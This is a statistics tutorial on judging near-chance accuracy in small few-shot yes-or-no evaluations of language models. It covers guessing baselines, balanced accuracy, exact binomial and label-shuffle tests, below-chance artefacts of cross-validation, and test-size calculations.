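# Reading accuracy near 0.5 on small two-answer tasks with few in-context examples

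## What a score of 0.53 on a two-answer task reports

Researchers measure what a language model can do largely by asking it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. Many of these tests allow only two answers, such as yes or no. Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. On a two-answer test, guessing each answer half the time, with no information about which is right, gives an average accuracy of 0.5, called the chance level.

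Scores slightly above chance are very common and hard to interpret. An accuracy of 0.53 may come from a model with a weak grasp of the task, or from a model with no grasp of it and a little luck. To tell these apart, a reader has to know how the researchers got the score.

Suppose a model receives a prompt with four worked examples, each a question with its right answer, followed by a new yes-or-no question. Without retraining, it has to pick up the task from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context or few-shot learning. It answers a set of new questions this way and scores 0.53.

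### Demonstrations, test items, demonstration sets and runs

A four-shot prompt contains four demonstrations, or worked examples. The number of demonstrations is easy to confuse with the number of test items, the questions the model is scored on, because papers tend to call both "examples". A four-shot prompt can be used with fifteen test items or fifteen thousand. The number of test items, written n, matters most for judging whether a score could be due to luck.

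A score often combines results from several demonstration sets and random seeds. A demonstration set is a particular selection and ordering of the four worked examples, and a random seed is a number that starts a computer's random choices. A run is one complete execution with a fixed configuration and seed. If researchers try five demonstration sets with three seeds each and ask the model the same 100 questions every time, they make 15 runs and collect 1,500 answers, but they still have only 100 test items.

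Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) distinguish these quantities in *FLEX*, a benchmark for few-shot learning. They define an "episode" as one set of training examples with its own test items, and they record how many episodes earlier studies used. The study that introduced GPT-3 used one, two others used five each, and another used 1,000; Bragg and colleagues chose 90. The score can change a lot with a different four examples in the prompt, and a single episode can't show how much.

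### Guessing as coin tossing

When counting right answers, we can treat a model with no knowledge of the task as a fair coin, tossed once per test item, with heads as a right answer. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts tutorial on evaluation statistics, treats capable models the same way, but with coins that land heads more than half the time.

Four coin tosses have 16 equally likely outcomes. One has no heads, four have one, six have two, four have three, and one has four. A guesser with four test items therefore has a 6 in 16 chance of scoring 0.5, a 4 in 16 chance of 0.75, and a 1 in 16 chance of a perfect 1.0. This spread of scores is called the null distribution because it assumes the guesser has no ability. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, point out that researchers usually treat random performance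 as the single value 0.5, although a guesser's accuracy follows a distribution around it.

The p-value of a score is the probability of scoring at least that high under the null distribution. For four right answers out of four, it is 1/16, or 0.0625. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a result as more than luck, so even a perfect score on a four-item test does not meet that threshold. With five items, a perfect score has a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03.

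More tosses make the null distribution narrower relative to its centre. The standard error measures this width as the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for right-or-wrong items as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the accuracy and n is the number of items. For a fair coin and 100 test items, this is √(0.25/100) = 0.05. A guesser with 100 items will land between 0.40 and 0.60 about 96 times in 100, and 0.53 is only 0.6 standard errors above the middle. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The product s(1 − s) is largest at s = 0.5, so for a given n, scores near 0.5 have the largest standard errors.

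Neuroscientists ran into the same problem earlier with small sets of brain recordings. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, describes the chance level as a theoretical value for infinite data sets. It cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached up to 70% accuracy on small two-class data sets whose labels carried no information.

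A p-value of 0.31 does not mean there is a 31% chance that luck alone produced the score. The calculation assumes that luck alone was at work, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A large p-value also does not show that the model lacks the ability, since the same score would be unsurprising under many other hypotheses. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found these mistakes widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

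### The missing denominator

A score of 0.53 is hard to interpret without the number of test items. The smallest test that can produce it has 15 items, since 8/15 rounds to 0.53 and no fraction with a smaller denominator does. But 16/30, 53/100 and 530/1000 are also reported as 0.53, and the larger tests give much stronger evidence about accuracy.

| Right answers | Standard error of a guesser | One-sided p-value | 95% confidence interval |
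|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 0.129 | 0.50 | 0.301 to 0.752 |
| 16 of 30 | 0.091 | 0.43 | 0.361 to 0.698 |
| 53 of 100 | 0.050 | 0.31 | 0.433 to 0.625 |
| 530 of 1000 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.499 to 0.561 |

The p-value for 8 of 15 is exactly one half, because eight is the smallest majority of 15 and a fair coin lands heads more often than tails in half of all sets of 15 tosses. Only the score on 1,000 items would be surprising if the model were guessing.

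The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each result, which is the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with it. Over many valid uses, the method that produces these intervals captures the true value 95% of the time, a guarantee that applies to the method rather than to any single interval. The intervals here are Wilson intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends them for small test sets over the textbook method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

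In the bottom row of the table, the p-value is below 0.05 even though the interval just includes 0.5. This happens because the p-value is one-sided, counting only scores of 0.53 or higher, while the interval allows for error in both directions. A two-sided p-value for 530 of 1000, which also counts scores of 0.47 or lower, would be about 0.06. Researchers should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before they see the score.

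Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.53, and researchers use 100 test items and require a p-value below 0.05. The model then needs at least 59 right answers, which it would get with probability 0.135. The researchers would therefore miss a real advantage over guessing more than six times in seven. So a score of 53 out of 100 is weak evidence either way about whether the model has any ability on the task. Reliably detecting such a small advantage takes far more test items.

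### Which answers count towards n

All this arithmetic depends on the test items being independent, like separate coin tosses. Miller explicitly assumes that the questions are drawn independently from a larger, unseen population. Running the same questions again does not increase the number of independent draws.

*CamSpokenNLI* (Ebika, 2026) contains 114 handwritten sentence pairs in Cameroon Pidgin English and matching pairs in Camfranglais, a mix of French, English and Pidgin. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The three answers are balanced, so chance accuracy is one third, and a model needs at least 47 right answers out of 114 for a p-value below 0.05. A model trained on Pidgin and tested on Camfranglais averaged 40.1% over three seeds and reached 47 in only one of them.

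All three runs used the same 114 test items, and an item whose wording happens to favour the right answer will favour it in every run. Pooling the runs as if they held 342 separate items would give 137 right answers and a p-value of about 0.005, which overstates the evidence. The average run had about 46 right answers, for which the p-value is about 0.07. Ebika concludes that the three seeds measure variation from initialisation and training order and are not independent evidence, and it describes transfer in this direction as suggestive only. The paper also prints the number of right answers beside each accuracy, so a reader can redo the test.

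Collecting several answers to each question raises the same difficulty. It reduces noise, but less than adding new questions would. In a worked example by Miller, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to every question reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it. More repeats can never reduce the variance by more than two thirds.

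Related questions can provide less information than the same number of independent ones. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in several languages. When Miller allowed for this grouping in real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. In the extreme case, if 1,000 yes-or-no items were 100 questions in ten wordings each, and the model's answer never changed with the wording, 530 right answers would be no stronger evidence than 53 out of 100, and the p-value would be 0.31 instead of 0.03.

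NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, 53 correct out of 100 is its exact benchmark accuracy. As an estimate of its generalized accuracy, 0.53 has a standard error of 0.05. People who say that a model "can do" a task nearly always mean the wider population of questions, so they need to take that standard error into account.

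### Why such scores are common

Part of the reason is that researchers choose hard tasks. A test that every model passes is of little use for finding models' limits, and Yauney and Mimno note that designers of few-shot tests make them difficult on purpose. They tested six fairly small models, with weights compressed to four bits each, on 16 multiple-choice tasks, using one, two or four demonstrations. The test sets held between 32 and 200 items. They also describe the common practice of trying many prompts and keeping the best, which can raise a model's score above 0.5 even if it is only guessing.

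Good test items are expensive, which keeps test sets small. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of a contract-reading data set in which law students and experienced attorneys labelled 510 documents at an estimated cost of about $2 million. Many researchers write their own items instead. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found newly handcrafted items in 43.3% of them. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often have to work out the error bars themselves.

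On the smallest test sets, a single answer can change accuracy by more than the gap between 0.50 and 0.53. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) examines a shared task on detecting whether words have changed their meaning, with test lists of 31 words for Swedish, 37 for English, 40 for Latin and 48 for German. One more correct answer on the Swedish list adds 3.2 percentage points.

Near-chance scores also come from probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, trained a linear classifier at each layer of a model on 80% of the data and scored it on the remaining 20%. One task was to predict whether a statement in a logic puzzle was true or false.

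Probes are often weak. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probe beat the best predictor built from the prompt alone by 2.4 points over all items but did 2.5 points worse on one subset, and results varied by 3 to 6 points between splits of the data. Small samples add uncertainty. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tested written descriptions of features inside robot-control models, using 24 video clips per test. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for a guesser. Each value was uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, so the researchers treated single descriptions as hypotheses.

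A probe may score poorly because the model lacks the information or because the information is in a form the probe cannot read. As an example of the second case, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

### Questions to ask of the score

Somebody who meets a 0.53 in a paper should want to know the following, roughly in this order, since there is no point in calculating a p-value against the wrong chance level:

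1. What would a system with no relevant ability score on these particular items? If 53% of the right answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" gets 0.53.
2. How many independent test items were there, how likely is a score this high by luck, and could the test have detected a small effect?
3. Would another four demonstrations, or the same four in another order, have given a similar score?
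4. How many prompts, layers or seeds did the researchers try before they arrived at this one?
5. If the score comes from a probe or another interpretability method, what did they compare it with?
6. How many runs did they make in all, and what became of the ones that failed?
7. Which claims about the model does the score support, once the other answers are in?

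## Finding the score that no ability would produce

If yes is the right answer to 53 of a test's 100 questions, a model that always answers yes will score exactly 0.53 every time, while a fair coin will average 0.5. A test therefore has several chance levels, one for each way of answering without information, and only some of them are 0.5.

A guesser that picks both answers equally often averages 0.5 accuracy whatever the mix of labels (the right answers). With 53 yes-items and 47 no-items, it gets 26.5 of the yes-items and 23.5 of the no-items right on average, or 50 out of 100. Yauney and Mimno prove that with m possible answers, uniform guessing averages 1/m however the labels divide. A model that always gives the more common answer instead scores that answer's share of the labels, called the majority-class baseline. On a test with 90 yes-items in 100, the baseline is 0.9. A model that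 answers yes to nearly everything, for whatever reason, also scores well when most labels are yes, even if it hasn't worked out which answer is more common.

### When answers have nothing to do with the labels

Most models fall somewhere between the fair coin and the constant answer. Let a be the share of items whose right answer is yes, and b the share of items to which the model answers yes. If the answers are unrelated to the labels, a fraction b of the yes-items will get a yes, and these make up ab of the whole test. A fraction 1 − b of the no-items will get a no, which adds (1 − a)(1 − b). The expected accuracy is

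ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, this comes to 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. Compared with 0.5, a model with these habits and no ability would look six points better than chance.

| Share of yes-labels (a) | Half the answers yes (b = 0.5) | 80% yes (b = 0.8) | All yes (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.53 | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.530 |
| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
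| 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.740 | 0.900 |

The top row is the reason to build balanced tests: if exactly half the labels are yes, lopsided answering cannot raise the expected score.

Some researchers use the special case where the guesser gives each answer in proportion to its share of the labels, so b = a and the chance level is a² + (1 − a)². *Comparison of EEG-Features and Classification Methods for Motor Imagery*, a study of patients with disorders of consciousness, used this chance level as its criterion for classifying brain recordings as imagined movement or rest. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* simulated the same kind of guesser and set its threshold at the upper end of the guesser's 95% confidence interval, to allow for luck. But with 60% yes-labels, proportional guessing averages 0.52, while always answering yes scores 0.60, so a classifier that scores 0.55 would beat proportional guessing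 but do worse than always answering yes.

In *The Dutch Draw*, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) looked for the strongest baseline among procedures that answer yes to a randomly chosen subset of a fixed size. For most common measures, the best expected score comes from answering yes to all or almost all of the items, or to none or almost none. For accuracy, each extra yes-answer changes the expected number of right answers by 2a − 1, where a is the share of items whose correct answer is yes, so more yes-answers always help when yes is the more common label. Van de Bijl and colleagues consider it a major warning sign when a trained model fails to beat this baseline.

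Beating a constant answer is a sensible standard for a model meant to be used as a predictor. As evidence about ability, it can be too harsh, because a model can have real information about the items and still score below a constant answer if it answers no too often. Comparing the model's accuracy with the formula's value for its own b tests whether its answers are related to the labels at all.

### Balanced accuracy

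Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on yes-items and the accuracy on no-items, serves much the same purpose without the formula. If a model answers yes to a fraction b of items regardless of the label, it gets b of the yes-items and 1 − b of the no-items right, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any b.

Suppose two models take a test with 60 yes-items and 40 no-items. A confusion table counts how each model's answers fall against the labels:

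| | Model A says yes | Model A says no | Model B says yes | Model B says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer yes | 46 | 14 | 25 | 35 |
| Right answer no | 33 | 7 | 12 | 28 |

Both models get 53 right, for an accuracy of 0.53. Model A has a balanced accuracy of (46/60 + 7/40)/2 = 0.471. It said yes 79 times, so by the formula unrelated answers would average an accuracy of 0.558, and its 0.53 is below that. Model B has a balanced accuracy of (25/60 + 28/40)/2 = 0.558. It said yes only 37 times, so unrelated answers would average 0.474, and its 0.53 is above that. Luck could still account for Model B's result, since the standard error of its balanced accuracy is about 0.05.

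Both methods always put a model on the same side of chance, because accuracy minus the formula's value equals 4a(1 − a) × (balanced accuracy − 0.5). On a test with equal numbers of yes- and no-items, balanced accuracy is the same as accuracy. Papers also report Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that the formula's value becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. Model A's kappa is −0.06 and Model B's is 0.11.

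Each measure needs its own chance level. For example, *Offline and simulated-online fNIRS decoding of ankle movements for prospective exo-ankle control* used light-based brain recordings to tell three classes apart, one of which made up half the data. The study compared its accuracies, 60.42% to 72.50%, with the majority-class baseline of 50%, and its balanced accuracies, 55.00% to 68.06%, with 33.3%.

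Guessing with a fair coin gives an average balanced accuracy of 0.5 even when one class is much larger than the other, but the scores vary more than they do with equal classes. *NeuroAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of models for brain recordings, calculates a threshold for each data set that guessing would rarely reach. It uses the binomial distribution, the distribution of heads in n coin tosses, as if balanced accuracy were plain accuracy on n items. For 100 items and the usual 5% limit, the threshold is 0.59. This works when the classes are about equal in size. With 90 yes-items and 10 no-items, however, the ten no-items determine half of the balanced accuracy, and a fair coin reaches 0.59 about 14% of the time.

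### The label-shuffle test

Lopsided answers can also make chance scores vary less than coin tossing would, which can decide whether a result counts as evidence. Suppose a model takes a balanced test with 200 yes-items and 200 no-items. It says yes 360 times and no 40 times, and gets 212 right, which is again an accuracy of 0.53. Every method so far gives a chance level of 0.5. Treating the 400 answers as coin tosses gives a one-sided p-value of 0.125.

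If k of the 40 no-answers fall on no-items, those k are right, and the other 40 − k fall on yes-items and are wrong. The remaining 160 + k yes-items all got a yes, so they are right. The total number of right answers is therefore k + (160 + k) = 160 + 2k, and 212 right answers means k = 26.

Now suppose the answers have nothing to do with the labels. Then the 40 items that got a no are in effect a random draw from the 400, and we would expect 20 of them to be no-items. The probability of exactly k follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

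P(k) = C(200, k) × C(200, 40 − k) / C(400, 40).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Van de Bijl and colleagues derive the same distribution for their random baselines. Summing P(k) from k = 26 to k = 40 gives a p-value of 0.033, about a quarter of what the coin-toss calculation gave for the same answers and score.

The standard deviation of k is 3.0, so the number of right answers has a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with 10 for coin-toss answers. In general, the accuracy of unrelated answers has a standard deviation of 2√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)/(n − 1)), which shrinks as b moves away from one half. A model that answers yes to everything always gets exactly 200 right on this test.

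The coin-toss calculation is valid, but it allows for a source of luck that this test lacks. If researchers drew each item at random from a population with half yes-labels, the number of yes-items would vary from test to test, and so would the accuracy of a model that nearly always says yes. Here the designers fixed the number at 200. A p-value calculated with that number fixed uses the evidence better, whether it comes out higher or lower.

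The hypergeometric calculation is an exact version of a label-shuffle test, also called a permutation test. A researcher who prefers simulation to formulas can proceed as follows:

1. Keep the model's answers as they are.
2. Reassign the right answers among the items at random, so that the number of yes-labels stays the same.
3. Score the answers against the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the share of scores at least as high as the real one.

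The null distribution should include the real score so that the p-value can never be zero. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* did this with 1,000 shuffles, giving a null distribution of 1,001 values. For a p-value near 0.03, the standard error is about 0.006 with 1,000 shuffles and about 0.002 with 10,000, so it is worth running 10,000 when the p-value is close to a threshold.

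Testing a probe against shuffled labels requires refitting it on every shuffle and repeating any choice that used the labels, such as the choice of layer. *Assessing the Statistical Significance of the Achieved Classification Error of Classifiers* describes the general test, which recomputes a classifier's error on each shuffled version of the data. *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, a 2026 study of gene activity in blood samples from sepsis patients and healthy people, shuffled the labels of 284 samples 1,000 times. Each time it selected the most promising genes again and fitted a new model, because keeping the original genes would have carried information from the real labels into the null distribution.

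#### What shuffling assumes

A label-shuffle test is exact only if the labels are exchangeable. *Assessing Statistical Significance in Microarray Experiments Using the Distance Between Microarrays* gives the condition that, if there is no effect, rearranging the labels in any way must not change the joint distribution of the data. That means every assignment of the yes-labels to the items must be equally plausible.

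When items are grouped, shuffling labels one by one can produce a null distribution that is too narrow. Suppose 400 items come from 40 documents with ten questions each, and all ten questions about a document have the same right answer. A model that reacts to a document's general tone may give the same answer to all ten and get them all right or all wrong. Shuffling single labels breaks up these blocks, so the researcher should keep each document's ten labels together and shuffle them between documents as a block.

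Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues studied this problem in brain data, where one person typically contributes many recordings (*Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, 2018). Classifiers can exploit this grouping to score above chance even when the two conditions do not differ. According to a summary by BCCN Munich, a neuroscience centre, the bias depends on the number of groups and how similar the members of each group are, and shuffling in blocks restores the intended false-positive rate.

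Other designs require shuffling labels only within groups. If every question appears once in a positive form and once negated, each pair has one yes and one no, so the only shuffle allowed is swapping the two labels within a pair. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* likewise shuffled labels separately within the correct and incorrect trials when it balanced its trials for reward.

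### Copying the demonstrations, and other cheap rules

A model can also answer a few-shot prompt without understanding the question, by repeating a label from the demonstrations. Language models tend to do this, so two simple rules are worth scoring on the same prompts. The first is to copy the last demonstration's label, and the second is to copy the most common label among the demonstrations, with a coin toss for ties.

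If the whole test uses one set of demonstrations, copying the last label gives the same answer every time, and so does copying the most common label unless there is a tie. The score is then that answer's share of the test. If each test item gets fresh demonstrations, the score depends on the pool they come from. Suppose 60% of the labels are yes, both in a large pool and in the test. Copying the last label means saying yes 60% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 0.52. A set of four has at least three yes labels with probability 0.475 and exactly two with probability 0.346. If half the ties go to yes, copying the most common label means saying yes 64.8% of the time, which gives an average accuracy of 0.53 by the formula above.

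Balanced accuracy deals with this case, since labels copied from independent demonstrations are unrelated to the right answer. It does not correct for a surface cue in the question itself. Suppose 12 of 100 balanced test items contain the word "never", and the right answer to 9 of those is "no". A model that answers "no" whenever it meets the word, and otherwise guesses, gets 9 + 44 = 53 right on average, and its balanced accuracy is 0.53. With enough items like these, the label-shuffle test would correctly give a tiny p-value, because the model's answers are related to the labels. *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* similarly notes that a small p-value from its own test means that the procedure picks up real information about the labels, but not that the chosen genes do better than an arbitrary set.

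Researchers can look for such cues by training or prompting a model on only part of each item. Ebika did this with the Cameroonian sentence pairs, on which chance is one third. With both sentences, models trained and tested on the same language variety averaged 44.7% on Pidgin and 46.2% on Camfranglais, above chance in every run. With only the second sentence, they averaged 41.8% and 47.1%. Ebika found no significant difference between the two kinds of model in 12 paired tests, including tests of transfer between the varieties. One possible cue is negation words, which appeared in 16% to 29% of the second sentences that followed from or contradicted the first, and in none of the neutral ones.

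With only 114 items per variety, these tests could have missed a modest benefit from the first sentence, and Ebika warns against reading "not significantly different" as "equivalent". But the experiment gives little reason to think that the models were comparing the two sentences. For a yes-or-no test, the equivalent baseline is the score of the best simple rule. That rule should be chosen using items outside the test set, because a search through enough words will always find one that happens to fit the test items.

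### Answers that are neither yes nor no

Language models may refuse, hedge, or reach the length limit before answering in the requested form. If a fraction u of the replies is unreadable and the scorer marks them wrong, a model that guesses each answer equally often in its readable replies will score (1 − u)/2 on average. With 10% unreadable replies, the chance level is 0.45. A score of 53 out of 100 would then mean that 53 of the 90 readable answers were right, an accuracy of 0.59 on those answers.

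It is tempting to drop the unreadable replies and report only the rest, but this creates a problem of its own if they are more frequent on one side. Imagine a model that says yes to everything on a test with 50 yes-items and 50 no-items, except that six of the no-items are so long that it never finishes its reply. The scorer has at least three ways to handle those six:

| Treatment of the six unreadable replies | Right answers | Accuracy |
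|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 50 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Leave them out | 50 of 94 | 0.53 |
| Count everything except yes as no | 56 of 100 | 0.56 |

The model's output is the same in all three rows, and it never includes a "no" reached by reasoning. Researchers should choose the scoring rule in advance and report the number of unreadable replies separately for yes-items and no-items. In a label-shuffle test, they can keep "unreadable" as a third answer that is wrong whichever label an item has.

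### Scores below chance

On 100 items, guessing with a fair coin gives a score of 0.47 or less about 31% of the time, exactly as often as it gives 0.53 or more. A score of 0.47 therefore needs no special explanation, and it doesn't justify concluding that the model "knows the answers but reverses them". A researcher who reversed the answers after every score below 0.5 would report 0.53 or better about 62% of the time, even if the answers came from a fair coin.

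A score far below 0.5 on a large test needs explaining. The cause may be a simple error. If the prompt uses "A" for no and the scoring program counts it as yes, a model with a true accuracy of 0.8 will score 0.2. Unreadable replies can also cause a low score. A less obvious cause is the way researchers divide a small set of items.

Suppose somebody writes 20 items, ten of each label, draws four as demonstrations and tests the model on the other 16. If the draw gives three yes and one no, the remaining items are seven yes and nine no. A model that always answers with the demonstrations' majority label then scores 7/16, or 0.4375. Because the pool is balanced, the majority label in the prompt is always the minority label in the test, so this strategy scores below 0.5 whenever the draw is uneven. Averaged over all possible draws, with a coin toss for ties, it scores 0.458. In a balanced pool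 of 1,000 items, the same three-to-one draw would leave 497 yes-items among 996, and the model would score about 0.499.

Probes can have the same problem during cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold out some of the data, train on the rest and test on the part held out. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) cite the extreme case, which Kohavi described in 1995. One item at a time is held out of a balanced data set, and the classifier predicts whichever label is more common among the rest. Holding out a yes-item leaves more no-items, so the classifier predicts no, and holding out a no-item makes it predict yes, so it is wrong every time and scores 0%.

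*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows a milder form of this effect in real classifiers. Their predictions drift towards the average training label, and holding out an item always shifts that average away from the item's own label. The effect lowers measured performance and can lead researchers to choose weaker regularisation (limits on a model's complexity) than they should. It also occurs when several items are held out at once. The paper proposes a rebalanced form of cross-validation. In a balanced two-answer set, holding out one yes-item and one no-item together also keeps the training labels balanced.

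Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) give a less familiar example in *The Same Analysis Approach*. A brain-imaging experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. To balance the order, A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the conditions have no effect, but the measurement is always 10 in the first trial and 20 in the second. Both conditions then average 15, and an ordinary comparison of means correctly finds no difference.

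If we hold out a run in which A came first, A has the values 10, 20 and 20 in the three training runs, and B has 20, 10 and 10, so a classifier learns that high values mean A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens with every other run, so the accuracy is again 0%. Adding more runs or participants does not solve the problem.

Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on known quantities as on the real data. In their example, accuracy was 100% using the condition itself, 50% using the run number, about 50% on average using random numbers, and 0% using the trial number, which pointed to trial number as the source of the problem. Holding out two runs at a time, one in each order, brought that 0% back to 50%. Someone training a probe can run the same check by replacing the activations with random numbers, or with each item's length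 or position in the file.

Small samples can push scores below chance without any such flaw in the design. In *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) studied cross-validated classifiers on data with few samples and weak effects. The distributions of scores were lopsided, with some scores far below chance but the most common score above it. Naive tests would therefore also produce too many successes. The paper recommends reporting p-values from randomisation tests rather than relying on accuracy alone.

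In a blog post named after the paper, Etzel (2016) rebuilt one of its examples with two barely different classes of 12 points each. Holding out four points per class moved the averages of the remaining points in the opposite direction, so the training and test averages lay on opposite sides. The classifier got one of the eight held-out points right. Etzel interprets such below-chance scores as poor performance in a weak experiment, not as a sign that the classifier has learned something in reverse. Etzel recommends looking for errors and increasing the experiment's power.

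In the comments, a researcher described a classifier that used neural recordings to tell which of two sounds had been played. It scored about 30%, but averaged the expected 50% with shuffled labels. Etzel replied that something was wrong, probably a labelling or processing mistake, and suggested first testing whether the classifier could tell sound from no sound. If it could, the next step was to check whether each part of the cross-validation held equal numbers of both sounds and whether the parts matched natural divisions of the data, such as sessions.

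## Testing one score against chance and choosing the number of test items

Researchers who know the chance level still have to judge whether a score exceeds it by more than luck would explain. The calculations below cover the simplest case, a balanced yes-or-no test with right-or-wrong marking and a chance level of 0.5. They assume a single score that nobody picked from several attempts, answers that don't lean heavily towards yes or no, and independent items. When *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) allowed for dependence between trials that shared a prompt and a game, its intervals for individual models became about four times as wide.

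### The exact binomial test

A guesser scores 1 or 0 on each item with equal probability. The average is 0.5, and every mark lies exactly 0.5 away from it, so the variance of one mark is 0.5² = 0.25. The variances of independent marks add up. The number of right answers among n items therefore has a variance of 0.25n and a standard deviation of 0.5√n. Dividing by n turns this into the standard error of the accuracy:

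0.5√n / n = 0.5/√n.

A quick test of a score s on n items is to compute z = (s − 0.5)/(0.5/√n), the number of standard errors by which s exceeds chance. If the model is only guessing and n is large, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. It then exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time and 1.96 about 2.5% of the time.

The exact binomial test needs no approximation. For k right answers out of n, it adds up the probabilities of k heads, k + 1 heads and so on up to n heads:

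p = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ.

The `binomtest` function in the Python library SciPy computes this sum. The table shows the lowest score with a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less and has two columns on statistical power.

| Test items | Lowest passing score | Its p-value | Chance that a true 0.53 passes | True accuracy that passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 right, 0.750 | 0.021 | 4% | 0.80 |
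| 50 | 32 right, 0.640 | 0.032 | 8% | 0.685 |
| 100 | 59 right, 0.590 | 0.044 | 14% | 0.626 |
| 200 | 113 right, 0.565 | 0.038 | 18% | 0.592 |
| 500 | 269 right, 0.538 | 0.049 | 38% | 0.556 |
| 1000 | 527 right, 0.527 | 0.047 | 59% | 0.540 |

A score of 0.53 passes the test only in the last row. The p-values are below 0.05 by varying amounts because the number of correct answers must be a whole number. With 20 items, 14 correct answers give a p-value of 0.058 and 15 give 0.021, so a guesser passes 2.1% of the time rather than 5%.

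On a small test, one answer can change whether a result is significant, as the step from 46 to 47 right answers does in Ebika's test. The evidence is nearly the same in both cases, so reporting the p-value is better than writing only "significant" or "not significant".

Published thresholds can differ from those in the table above because they come from two-sided tests. In *Better than random?*, Müller-Putz, Scherer and colleagues (2008) calculated chance limits for brain-computer interfaces, which classify brain signals. For 100 trials, their 95% limits run from 40.39% to 59.61%, and they conclude that a classifier with 59 right answers does not differ significantly from a random one, though 59 passes in the table. A guesser gets 59 or more right 4.4% of the time, which is within the table's 5% limit but above the 2.5% that a two-sided test allows for high scores, since the other 2.5% covers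 scores far below chance.

A one-sided test suits the question of whether a model does better than guessing, but researchers who choose it cannot then call a very low score significant. Switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test after seeing a score of 0.59 would double the risk of wrongly concluding that the model beats chance. The row labels in the Müller-Putz tables count trials per class, so the row for 20 trials describes a two-class test with 40 items, for which the upper 5% limit for chance is 65%.

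### How many items a score of 0.53 needs

An observed 0.53 passes the one-sided test when 0.03 is at least 1.645 standard errors:

0.03 ≥ 1.645 × 0.5/√n, so √n ≥ 27.4 and n ≥ 752.

For a two-sided test, 1.96 replaces 1.645, and n must be at least 1,068. At the usual 5% level, an accuracy of 0.53 is therefore significantly above chance with about 750 independent items in a one-sided test, or 1,070 in a two-sided test. The exact test requires slightly more, about 785 and 1,100, because it takes into account that the number of correct answers must be a whole number. For example, 371 correct out of 700 has a one-sided p-value of 0.061, and 424 out of 800 has 0.048.

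These numbers are for judging an existing score and are too small for planning a test. If a model's true accuracy is 0.53 and the lowest passing score on a 750-item test is also 0.53, the model will score below it about half the time, so the test has only about 50% power.

To reach 80% power, the passing score has to lie far enough below 0.53 that four in five measurements exceed it. The passing score is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n. When the true accuracy is 0.53, measured scores have a standard error of √(0.53 × 0.47/n) = 0.499/√n, and 80% of them exceed 0.53 − 0.842 × 0.499/√n. Setting the two expressions equal gives

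0.03 = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.499)/√n,

so √n = 1.242/0.03 = 41.4, and n is about 1,715. With 1.96 in place of 1.645, n is about 2,180. Detecting a true accuracy of 0.53 reliably thus takes roughly 1,700 items one-sided and 2,200 two-sided.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reports that the textbook formula was badly calibrated when used to audit whether test questions had leaked into training data. The formula works well for accuracy near 0.5, where an exact calculation gives a power of 79.4% with 1,716 items and 80.6% with 1,750.

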